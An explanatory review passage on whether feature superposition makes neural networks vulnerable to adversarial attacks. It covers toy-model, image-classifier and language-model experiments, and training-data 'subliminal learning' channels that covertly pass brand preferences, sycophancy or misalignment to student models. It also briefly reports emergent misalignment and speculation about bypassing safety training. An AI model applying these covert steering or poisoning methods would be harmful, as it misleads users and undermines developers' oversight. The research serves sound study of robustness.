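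The best attack changes each input coordinate in proportion to $v_i^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is the encoder's direction for that coordinate. When classes are orthogonal, the attack changes only coordinates that carry evidence about classes $j$ and $k$. In superposition, the directions for evidence about unrelated classes also overlap with $w_k - w_j$, so the attack changes those coordinates too.

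The pentagon shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the five directions represent five classes, one input coordinate gives the evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Suppose also that the network reads each class along the direction in which it stores it, as Stevinson and colleagues' trained models approximately do. An attacker who wants to change the network's answer from class 2 to class 1 does best to change the five coordinates in the proportions 0.69, −0.69, −1.12, 0 and 1.12. The largest changes are to the coordinates for classes 3 and 5, which are neither the source nor the target.

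Suppose an input contains evidence of 1 for class 2 and 0 for every other class, and that evidence can be negative. A perturbation of length 0.37 makes the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal, and a slightly longer one makes the network answer class 1. That answer is wrong, because the input still contains evidence of 0.86 for class 2 and 0.14 for class 1. If the features were orthogonal, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.71 to make the scores equal. The evidence for the two classes would then be equal too, so if any further change switched the answer, the new answer would be correct.

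The proposition covers only two classes at a time. In this example, the attack raises class 5's score faster than class 1's. Class 5's score starts too low to change the result, but from another starting point the network might output class 5 instead. Stevinson and colleagues note that a targeted attack may have to account for such additional boundaries.

### When the same attack works on another model

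Their second proposition concerns two models whose geometry differs only by a rotation or reflection $Q$, so that $E' = QE$ and $w'_c = Qw_c$ for every class. The best attack direction for the second model is

$$E'^{\top}(w'_k - w'_j) = E^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(w_k - w_j) = E^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

because $Q^{\top}Q = I$. It is the same as for the first model.

This result is not very informative on its own, because rotating the encoder and the readouts together leaves every score unchanged. The two models compute exactly the same function, so they have the same weaknesses. Elhage and colleagues had already observed that rotating the weights of their toy model gives an identical model. A more useful prediction is that attacks should transfer between separately trained models to the extent that training gives their features the same pattern of overlaps.

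An attack may not transfer between two models even if they have the same number of features per dimension. Suppose a second model also arranges its features in a pentagon, but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Feature 1's neighbours are now the features that were far from it, so every overlap of 0.309 becomes −0.809 and vice versa. The best attack on feature 1 in the first model has no effect on its linear readout in the second, because the contributions cancel exactly. If the attack leaves feature 1 itself unchanged, it raises the readout by 1.22ε in the first model but lowers it by 0.82ε in the second.

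Whether separately trained models arrange their features similarly seems to depend on the data. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models tend to place features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. Strong correlations therefore leave fewer possible arrangements, and in Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic experiments, attack transfer rose from 5 to 98 percent as the correlations became more restrictive. At the other extreme, Olah and colleagues trained two toy models on uncorrelated features from different random starts. The useful weights agreed, but the interference weights in one model were independent of those in the other, so an attack that relied on them in one model would be unlikely to work in the other.

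If the features of two models overlap in the same way, an attacker may be able to use the same input on both without access to the second model's weights. In this respect the attack goes further than Aleph One's method, which needed a different input for each program.

### What the formula does not establish

For any linear readout, with or without superposition, the best attack follows the gradient of the difference between the target class's score and the source class's score. When features are orthogonal, this attack adds evidence for the target class and removes evidence for the source class, which will eventually change the correct answer as well. Only the changes to unrelated classes come from overlap.

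This limits what one can conclude when a real attack matches the formula. PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the formula itself, so a close match is likely whether or not the features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues take the match in their synthetic models as evidence that PGD systematically exploits superposition. Shi and colleagues more cautiously say that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Removing the overlap and checking whether the attacks stop gives much better evidence.

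Overlap can also have causes other than a shortage of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, may have overlapping readout directions because they share visual features. A layer with spare dimensions could therefore have the same kind of interference, and widening it wouldn't necessarily help.

The strength of the best attack also depends on the encoder, through the length of $E^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$. This length can be large because the readouts overlap with many features or because the encoder turns small changes in the input into large changes in activation. A network with orthogonal features could therefore still be easy to attack because of its encoder.

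## Controlled experiments on toy models and image classifiers

The most direct test of whether superposition causes adversarial examples is to remove the overlap between features and see whether the attacks stop. Researchers have done this only in small networks and artificially narrow layers, where they know the features in advance and can control how much those features overlap. In ordinary image classifiers, they have mostly looked at whether the attacks and the overlaps share a pattern.

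### Changing the sparsity of the features

Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained versions of their toy model on increasingly sparse data, which led it to store more features in the same number of dimensions. They attacked each version with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

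Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment, using 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, lowering the probability that a feature is present from 1 in the first model to 0.1 in the last. The attacks were again a tenth as long as the average input. The baseline was the first model, which had no superposition.

With Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. This is partly expected, because the attack on each feature is calculated from its row of overlaps, and the typical length of those rows grows with features per dimension. The result still shows that the ReLU and the bias, which the calculation leaves out, don't stop the attack.

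That attack targets one output at a time, so it may not cause the largest total error. For their main results, Gorton and Lewis instead added a little noise to the input before taking a single gradient step. The noise was meant to avoid ReLUs that give no gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a striking dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

They don't explain the dip, but they conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. Opposite pairs may be harder to attack because each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small contributions. The ReLU also removes the negative interference when the target feature is absent. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports that the features that survive adversarial training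 cluster near this arrangement, which fits this explanation. However, the correlation of 0.99 under the other attack makes a similar dip there unlikely, so the dip may depend on the attack as well as the arrangement.

The researchers directly changed sparsity in these experiments, which changes the amount of superposition but also the data on which they test each model. The average input at the sparse end is about a third as long as at the dense end, so the attacker's budget is also about a third as large. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a model look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are open. They also found the same trend among adversarially trained models, whose superposition had changed while the data stayed the same. However, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that, in other networks, adversarial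 training can also increase the estimated number of features.

### A classifier with a known correct answer

The toy model only reconstructs its input, so attacks on it can increase the reconstruction error but can't cause a wrong classification. Stevinson and colleagues therefore built a small classifier. Its input consists of $k$ groups of numbers. Each group gives the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network uses one linear map to compress the input to $m$ dimensions and another to compute a score for each class. The trained models were more than 95 percent accurate.

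Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after each perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. With photographs, researchers have to assume that a small change doesn't alter the correct label.

They first measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations that PGD found and the best attack according to their formula. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random perturbations it was zero. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the decoder did not change the figures for the two larger models.

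Attacks without access to the gradients are a somewhat better test, since PGD would come close to the formula in any linear network. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input, and 0.55 for Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and no gradient. Some similarity is guaranteed even here, because in a linear network a perturbation can raise one class's score relative to another's only if part of it points along the predicted direction.

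### Transfer between separately trained models

To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tend to occur together. In one condition, all inputs were independent. In another, they paired the classes, so that an input for one class was active whenever its partner was. In the third, "global" condition, they arranged the classes in a ring and made neighbouring classes likely to be active together. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of models trained from different random starts.

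| Data | Similarity of overlaps, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity of overlaps, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

Similarity here is the correlation between two models' lists of overlaps. Attacks transferred much more often when the data led separately trained models to the same arrangement of features, as expected if the attacks depend on particular overlaps. But the researchers changed the data rather than the arrangement itself, so correlated data could also have affected transfer in some other way.

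Pairing affected the arrangement much less in the larger model. With 90 classes, the pairs can be arranged in many ways relative to one another while each pair stays at right angles. If real training data mostly contain local correlations like these, separately trained networks may have quite different overlaps, and this mechanism would explain little of the transfer between them.

### Removing the overlap

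When Stevinson and colleagues made the layer as wide as the number of classes, the network learned orthogonal class directions. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size the researchers tested. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

This is the closest result in the toy experiments to a crash that disappears once an engineer adds a size check. But as Shi and colleagues point out, it changes the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. A fixed-width network with more features than dimensions cannot represent them all orthogonally, so the experiment removes the overlaps by giving the network more dimensions per class. Either change might make the network more robust.

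Stevinson and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying the number of classes at two fixed widths. The table shows the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly after an attack of length up to 0.2.

| Width of layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
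| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100 percent even though no attack counted as successful without superposition. This is probably because the figures also reflect ordinary errors and perturbations that change the correct answer.

Accuracy falls steeply along both rows. Adding classes also makes the task harder, since there are more wrong answers to choose from, but this can't explain most of the fall. The network withstood 11.1 percent of attacks with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, and 87.2 percent with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The ratio of classes to dimensions doesn't explain everything either. At four classes per dimension, the wider network was three times as likely to withstand an attack, although the gain formula for evenly spread features would give both networks the same factor.

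In another experiment, the researchers kept a bottleneck but changed the overlaps by forcing one class's direction to stay orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change the inputs for the orthogonal class. This is good evidence that overlap determines which unrelated inputs an attacker changes, but it doesn't show how much harder the network became to attack.

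Together, the synthetic experiments are strong evidence that superposition is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim this, but say they haven't shown that superposition is necessary.

### Vision transformers with a narrow final layer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through layers that combine information across patches. Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers from scratch on several sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as trucks, horses and ships. They inserted a linear layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. This let them control how much the class directions overlapped at the end of the network, while the earlier layers kept their usual width.

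In one example, an attack made the network classify a truck as a car. The perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", consistent with how those classes' directions overlapped with the direction from truck to car.

To measure this across many attacks, the researchers computed two numbers for each class. One was how strongly the perturbation pushed that class's score, according to the gradient at the pixels. The other was the dot product of the class's readout direction with the difference between the target's and the source's directions. They then correlated the two lists, excluding the source and target classes because including them would have raised the correlation automatically. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range.

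| Width of final layer | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation between attack and interference | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

As the layer widens, the overlaps shrink and the attacks correlate less with them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation also fell, from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The ResNet's accuracy on clean images stayed above 94 percent at every width, so the trend isn't just a side effect of the transformer's poor accuracy in the narrowest layer.

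However, some of this trend is built into the measure. In a two-dimensional layer, a change that favours the target over the source must, to a first approximation, point within 90 degrees of the predicted direction. If the class directions were spread evenly around a circle, random choices among such changes would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6. At ten dimensions, the ten classes can sit almost equally far apart, so the other classes hardly overlap with the direction from source to target, which leaves little pattern for an attack to follow. The correlation of 0.89 is well above the baseline of 0.6, but the fall to 0.16 is weaker evidence about the cause of the attacks than it seems.

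The more important result, in the last column of the table, is that giving each class its own dimension stopped every attack in the synthetic task but made almost no difference in the vision transformers. Of the images that the network originally classified correctly, it still classified about 20 percent correctly under attack at two dimensions, and only about 15 percent at ten.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue against a different explanation, that a narrow layer simply makes a network less capable and more fragile in general. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects rose along with accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. The argument is reasonable, but the same figures count against overlap in the final layer as the main source of vulnerability. Similarly, an engineer who added a size check to one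 buffer and saw nearly as many crashes would conclude that most of them came from somewhere else. The vulnerability in these networks might come from superposition in earlier layers, which the researchers didn't control, or from something unrelated to superposition.

### The same pattern without a bottleneck

Real classifiers don't usually have a two-dimensional layer, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without one. They varied weight decay, a standard training penalty that keeps weights small, and measured how many dimensions the 384-dimensional final representation used (the number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of its variance). As they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attack and interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

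A network can therefore end up with overlapping class directions even when it has plenty of room to avoid them. The researchers conclude that standard regularisation may create adversarial vulnerabilities. But they report the pattern of the attacks here, not how many succeeded, and the measure again favours representations that use few dimensions. The correlation of 0.14 came from a weight decay of 0.1, the setting they used in their bottleneck experiments, and the effect became large only at much stronger weight decay.

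Another of their experiments suggests that the pattern depends on how well the network has learned the task. They took an existing vision transformer, trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, and adapted it to CIFAR-10 with the same kind of bottleneck. It reached nearly 100 percent accuracy. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random from one training run to the next.

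The networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had instead converged on similar arrangements, such as placing cats close to dogs. The researchers attribute this to the same pairs of classes being hard for each network to distinguish. An accurate, pretrained classifier may lack this shared structure, at least in its final layer. Attacks that transfer between such classifiers would then have to rely on shared overlaps in earlier layers or have another explanation.

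### A drawn digit that exploits the overlap

The attacks described so far all use an algorithm or a formula to choose the perturbation. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, an undated paper by Wilkinson and Anley from the security firm NCC Group, describes an attack in which a person can draw the perturbation. The firm allotted 16 days to this preliminary work, and the paper still contains notes about graphs to add.

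Their model classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. It first computes up to 128 features from the pixels, of which it uses nearly 40. It then splits into two branches. One passes the features straight to the final classifier. The other compresses them into two dimensions, expands them again using the transpose of the same weights with a bias and a ReLU, and passes the result to the same classifier. The two branches perform almost equally well on ordinary digits, with 95.81 percent accuracy without compression and 94.34 percent with it.

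Wilkinson and Anley plotted the feature directions in the two-dimensional layer and saw that the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. An image that activated features for both 3 and 0 should therefore produce a vector pointing towards 5. They first added the image that most strongly activates one of the 3 features to the image that most strongly activates one of the 0 features. Then they drew a cruder mixture of a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only the darkest and lightest pixel values.

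For the drawn image, only one feature for 0 and two for 3 were active before the squeeze. Afterwards, four features for 5 were active, and the branch classified the image as a 5. The other branch, which received the same features without the squeeze, favoured 3. This is the same error as in the pentagon example, where two active features add up to a false reading of the one between them.

The comparison is unusually direct because the two branches use the same image, initial features and final classifier, so the different answers must come from the two-dimensional layer. However, the paper describes only a couple of images and gives no success rate. The drawing also isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it isn't a slightly altered normal digit, and a 3 mixed with a 0 has no agreed correct answer, although "5" is clearly wrong.

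Wilkinson and Anley are interested in what an attacker could do without control over individual pixels, for instance by arranging unusual objects in front of a camera. They expect, but haven't tested, that such attacks would withstand changes in viewing conditions better than faint noise does, because the attacks use features that the network has learned to recognise reliably. They don't claim to explain ordinary adversarial examples.

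### From two dimensions to thousands

With dozens of features in two dimensions, large overlaps are inevitable. Wilkinson and Anley therefore trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to about 1,000 dimensions, and measured how far each feature's worst neighbour was from perpendicular to it. The average fell to around 8 degrees as the models grew, then rose to about 12 degrees somewhere between 256 and 512 dimensions. They have no convincing explanation for the rise. An angle of 12 degrees corresponds to an overlap of about 0.21, so an attacker would need about five such neighbours at full strength to imitate the target feature. But the 12 degrees describes only the worst neighbour, so a feature may not have five neighbours that overlap with it that much.

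They also examined one dictionary from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Each entry's largest overlap with another averaged 0.49, and its 27th largest averaged 0.25. They conclude that any four of a feature's 27 nearest neighbors could together imitate it. This probably overestimates what an attacker could do, because some of the overlap may reflect related meanings, as they acknowledge, and SAEs can split one feature into several similar entries. An input that activates four near-copies of a feature in effect already contains that feature, so it would not be much of an attack.

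Even large overlaps would not be enough on their own. Wilkinson and Anley point out that an attacker would also have to find the relevant features and activate them together in the same layer. In their digit classifier, an attacker can do this just by drawing two shapes in one image. In a language model, features from different words may have to reach the same position through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Wilkinson and Anley don't know how an attacker could make attention gather a combination of features that the model never encountered in training.

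## Interference attacks on language models

The SAE directions in Gemma 2 suggest that features in language models overlap, but an attacker can use the overlap only if strengthening one feature changes what the model outputs about another. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, then tried the overlaps they had found on much larger models, up to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

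### Unrelated features that overlap

The researchers needed pairs of features with similar directions but unrelated meanings. They compared directions by taking the cosine similarity between entries in public SAEs, which had 32,768 dictionary entries each. To compare meanings, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each entry, turned the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model, and compared the vectors. They then grouped entries with similar descriptions and drew each pair from two different groups.

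Large overlaps are uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 86 percent of pairs had an overlap below 0.1. But a dictionary of this size contains many pairs, and the researchers collected 459,229 that appeared in both models, had an overlap above 0.4, and had little similarity in meaning.

Some of these pairs are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini to look for indirect connections, at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7 percent of pairs. One pair joined playing cards with studies by an economist named Card. In another test, GPT-5-mini compared overlapping pairs with pairs that barely overlapped but had equally similar descriptions. It judged the overlapping pair more closely related 64.3 percent of the time. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect related meanings, as with the classes for cats and dogs.

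### Changing the activations directly

In their simplest attack, Gong and colleagues add a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's activations while it processes an unfinished sentence. For example, they gave Pythia-70M the words "In the next week, we will go to" and added the direction of a feature for certain surnames. This raised the probability of "Berlin" as the next word by 2.5 percentage points.

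To measure such effects across many features, they compare the model's predictions with $T_f$, the set of tokens that most strongly activate the target feature $f$. If $O(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ and $E_t$ is its embedding, the score is

$$c = \sum_t O(t)\,\max_{s \in T_f}\cos(E_t, E_s).$$

A prediction therefore counts towards the target even if it is only similar to one of the target's tokens. The effect of an attack is the relative change in $c$. A simpler measure adds up the probabilities of the tokens in $T_f$.

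Adding $\alpha v_i$ to the activations necessarily changes the readout of the target feature $j$ by $\alpha v_j^{\top}v_i$, so at an overlap of 0.4 the attacker gets 40 percent of the readout change that pushing the target directly would produce. The experiment can show whether the later layers act on this change.

Features that overlap with a target feature can steer a language model's output toward it to some extent. In tests of 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-Small, the effect on the output grew with the overlap, even after controlling for similarity in meaning. When the analysis was repeated in one layer of Pythia-70M with descriptions from a different model, overlapping features again steered the output far more strongly than random ones.

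The effect in GPT-2-Small was about a hundredth of the effect in Pythia-70M. The gap narrowed to about a factor of ten once the researchers dropped target features that barely responded even to their own direction. With those features excluded, strongly overlapping features raised the probability of the target's tokens about a hundredfold on the simpler measure, in both models and in Gemma-2-2B. However, a token that goes from 0.001 percent to 0.1 percent is still very unlikely to appear.

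These are also best-case scores, because the researchers tried strengths from −20 to 20 for each sentence and kept whichever helped most. Even a useless direction would often seem to help this way, so the comparison with random features is much more informative than the raw scores. Because they tried both signs, they also didn't test the interference account's most specific prediction, that a positive push should raise the target when the overlap is positive and lower it when the overlap is negative.

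The researchers got effects roughly ten times larger with *token gradients*. They took the token that most strongly activates an overlapping feature, computed a gradient for it at that feature's layer, and added the resulting vector to the activations. However, the effect hardly depended on the amount of overlap, and gradients from the target feature itself worked less well than those from overlapping features. If interference were responsible, more overlap should help, and the target's own gradients should work best. The researchers suggest that token gradients don't track the overlaps between SAE directions, which are somewhat arbitrary. If so, the larger effect is not much evidence for interference.

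They also changed individual neurons. A few "super-neurons" had strong connections to more than 500 features, even counting each group of similar features as one. Multiplying a super-neuron's activation by up to 20 changed the output much more than doing the same to other neurons, but switching it off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections.

Neurons like these do imply overlap, at least among the SAE's directions. A connection counted only if its strength was above 0.2. If strength is the component of a unit-length feature direction along the neuron, fewer than 25 mutually orthogonal features could qualify, because the squares of their components cannot add up to more than 1. But the average overlap among 500 qualifying features could still be as low as about 0.04. Amplifying a neuron twentyfold produces activations that the model would rarely generate, so a large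 change in the output isn't very surprising.

### Attacks that use only text

All of these interventions require access to the model's activations while it runs, but a remote attacker can usually send only text. Someone with access to the activations can already make the model output almost anything, so they gain little from these interventions, just as the user of an unprivileged command-line program gains little by overflowing its buffers.

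Gong and colleagues describe two of their tests on larger models as "black-box", but only one fits this description. The other used token gradients, which brought relevant words into the ten most likely predictions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B more than 95 percent of the time for places, names and emotions. This method does not require an SAE for the larger model, but it does require access to the model's internals. For Llama, the researchers computed the gradients in the first half of the layers and added them to the activations there.

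The other test uses only text. The researchers took snippets that strongly activate an overlapping feature and placed them before an unfinished sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, putting "(placement from placement)" before "In the next weekend we will go to" raised the probability of "Paris" by 1.1 percentage points.

A broader test used tokens associated with overlapping features in the two small models. It measured how often inserting these tokens brought words of a given type into the 30 most likely predictions. The table shows how much more often high-overlap tokens did this than random ones, in percentage points.

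| Target type | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | +1.9 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +0.9 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | −3.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotions | +5.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
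| Times | +4.0 | +10.1 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

In the three larger models, the advantage averages about 1.5 points, and the researchers mark 15 of the 24 differences as statistically significant. So there is some transfer, but the effect is small. For places in Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 24.5 percent with random tokens, 28.2 percent with high-overlap tokens and 37.2 percent with tokens from the target features.

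The results for the two small models are harder to explain by interference. These are the models in which the researchers measured the overlaps, yet high-overlap tokens did worse than random ones in 7 of 16 comparisons. If the overlaps often fail to help there, it's unclear why they would explain the success in larger models. Ordinary associations between words may be a better explanation. "Placement" might make a place name slightly more likely in any model trained on English, whether or not its features are in superposition.

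Another possibility is that the snippets activate the right features in the wrong place and attention doesn't bring them together. The overlap figures that Wilkinson and Anley report for Gemma 2 don't measure this, and they cover only layer 20.

It's also doubtful that these shifts in probability cause harm. A word can enter the top 30 and still almost never appear in the output. An attacker who wants the model to mention Paris can write "Paris" in the prompt, which would probably work better. Interference would be useful mainly for concealment, if it let an attacker influence the output with text that seemed unrelated to the target.

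Gong and colleagues tested whether an attack leaves the model's general performance intact, which is one aspect of concealment. They applied 174 of their gradient vectors to Llama-3.1-8B at a quarter of the original strength and gave it 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Accuracy was 77.2 percent without intervention and fell by an average of 2.77 percent with one. Some vectors reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent and still had a visible effect. One of these, from a feature for numerical data, raised the probability of "Paris" as the next word to 13 percent after the prompt "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in". But applying the vectors again required access to the model's activations.

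The researchers published their code but withheld the list of directions shared by the two small models, because it could help attackers. They say the next step is to test whether the interventions affect more substantial tasks in larger models. Wilkinson and Anley speculate that interference might eventually let an attacker bypass a model's safety training, but they haven't tried this on a language model.

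### Numbers that make a model prefer cats

Zur, Loftus and colleagues report a much larger effect from text alone in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. When they told the language model Qwen-2.5 7B in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it loved the number 23, its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 percent. The number 087 similarly moved "owl" into the five most likely answers. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

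They found these numbers by working in the opposite direction, telling the model to love owls, asking for its favourite animal, and finding the most probable number among the unlikely answers. They attribute the link to *token entanglement*, a form of interference in the output layer in which raising one token's score also raises the scores of tokens with overlapping output vectors.

However, the overlap between output vectors poorly predicts which numbers work. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared 18 animals with 1,110 number tokens in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The correlation between the similarity of two output vectors and the number's effect on the animal averaged 0.19 in the 8B model and 0.11 in the 70B model.

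Velmurugan also ran each model on two prompts with different numbers and copied the activations at the final position from one run into the other. When he did this halfway through the layers, the 70B model's animal scores mostly followed the copied activations, with a coefficient of 0.77, compared with 0.04 for the 8B model. Much of what determines the larger model's answer is therefore present at the final position halfway through the network, well before the model uses the output vectors. Features might still interfere in those earlier layers, but this experiment doesn't test that.

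As an attack, the method has an obvious limitation. Whoever writes the system prompt could simply tell the model to prefer cats.

### Interference through training data

Entangled tokens may matter more when an attacker can influence training. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a "teacher" model that prefers owls and generates sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences comes to prefer owls too. The same process can transmit misaligned behaviour.

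Zur and colleagues propose that a teacher instructed to like owls also produces numbers entangled with "owl" slightly more often, and that a student that learns to favour those numbers becomes more likely to say "owl". For most animals, they found that the entangled numbers were unusually common in the corresponding training data. If this is the only mechanism, removing improbable tokens from the data should stop the transfer. In GPT-4.1 nano, removing them reduced the success rate from 60 to about 28 percent, so either some entangled tokens survived the filter or the preference also transfers in another way.

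*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) provides a more direct test. Madl fine-tuned a teacher, based on Pythia-410M, to favour one token, such as "seven". He then trained a student to match the teacher's predictions on random text, but left "seven" out of the training loss, so the student never received a signal to produce it. The student's probability of producing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from less than 0.01 percent to about 50 percent.

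The arithmetic resembles the interference formula. The model scores token $t$ by $w_t^{\top}h$, where $w_t$ is the token's output vector. To raise the scores of other tokens, training can shift $h$ along their output vectors by roughly $\sum_j b_j w_j$, where $b_j$ is the size of the shift along $w_j$. The score of the omitted token $\tau$ then changes by

$$\sum_j b_j\, w_{\tau}^{\top}w_j,$$

which is large if $w_\tau$ overlaps with the vectors of the tokens that the teacher favours.

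Madl removed this overlap by making the output vector for "seven" orthogonal to those of its nearest neighbours. The probability fell below 0.1 percent, while the model's performance on ordinary text didn't change. An edit of the same size in a random subspace had no effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the orthogonalizing edit reduced a probability from 54 percent to almost zero, and the random edit again had no effect.

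Making a vector orthogonal to its neighbours also shortens it, which could itself lower the token's score, so Madl ran further tests that left the vector unchanged. When he also left the 100 nearest neighbours out of the training loss, the omitted token's probability fell from 49 to 3 percent, but leaving out equally common random tokens had no effect. Training a student to favour the neighbours raised the omitted token's probability to 13 percent, even without a specially trained teacher. Madl's experiments provide much stronger causal evidence than those with SAE features because he changed the overlap itself and included a suitable control.

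An attacker wouldn't need to know much about the student. Two separately trained Pythia models had very similar sets of neighbours for each token. The trait also passed from a Pythia teacher to RedPajama-3B, a model with different training data and a different random start. For ten commercial brand names, the student's probability of producing the omitted name averaged 40 percent. A company that trained a model on the outputs of someone else's model could therefore find its model promoting a brand that the company had removed from the training targets.

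But the overlaps in this experiment are mostly between related words. The nearest neighbours of "seven" are "eight", "nine" and "six", and those of "owl" include "eagle". Madl attributes the overlap to the shortage of dimensions in the output layer, but if the overlap mostly reflects related meanings, the attack exploits learned similarity more than superposition.

The mechanism also doesn't explain every kind of transfer. In an experiment with number sequences, which was closer to the original experiment, removing the overlap eliminated the effect, but the effect was only 1.7 percent to begin with. Madl doesn't claim that overlap is the main cause of transfer in that setting. He also trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, and the student acquired 63 percent of this tendency even though he left words of agreement and correction out of the loss. When he also left out those words'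 neighbours, the figure fell only to 59 percent. Behaviour that depends on the situation seems to pass mainly through the network's internal computation, where nobody has run an equivalent test of overlap.

More complex abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at counting letters. Counting requires a computation rather than a preference for one token, so overlap between output vectors probably doesn't fully explain the transfer.

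It's unclear how reliable subliminal learning would be as an attack. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a small, low-rank matrix to its existing weights. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student model named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9 percent with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9 percent.

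These results don't contradict Madl's, since he trained all the weights and still found transfer. His students mostly learned from the teacher's full probabilities, though, which carry more information than sampled numbers. An attacker who can supply only text has a weaker channel, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest the attack may fail if the developer uses a different training setup.

### Emergent misalignment

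Fine-tuning on narrow data can also have broad, unintended effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) studies one example, in which GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Superposition could in principle cause this. If the direction for insecure code overlaps with directions for other harmful behaviour, training that strengthens the first would also strengthen the others.

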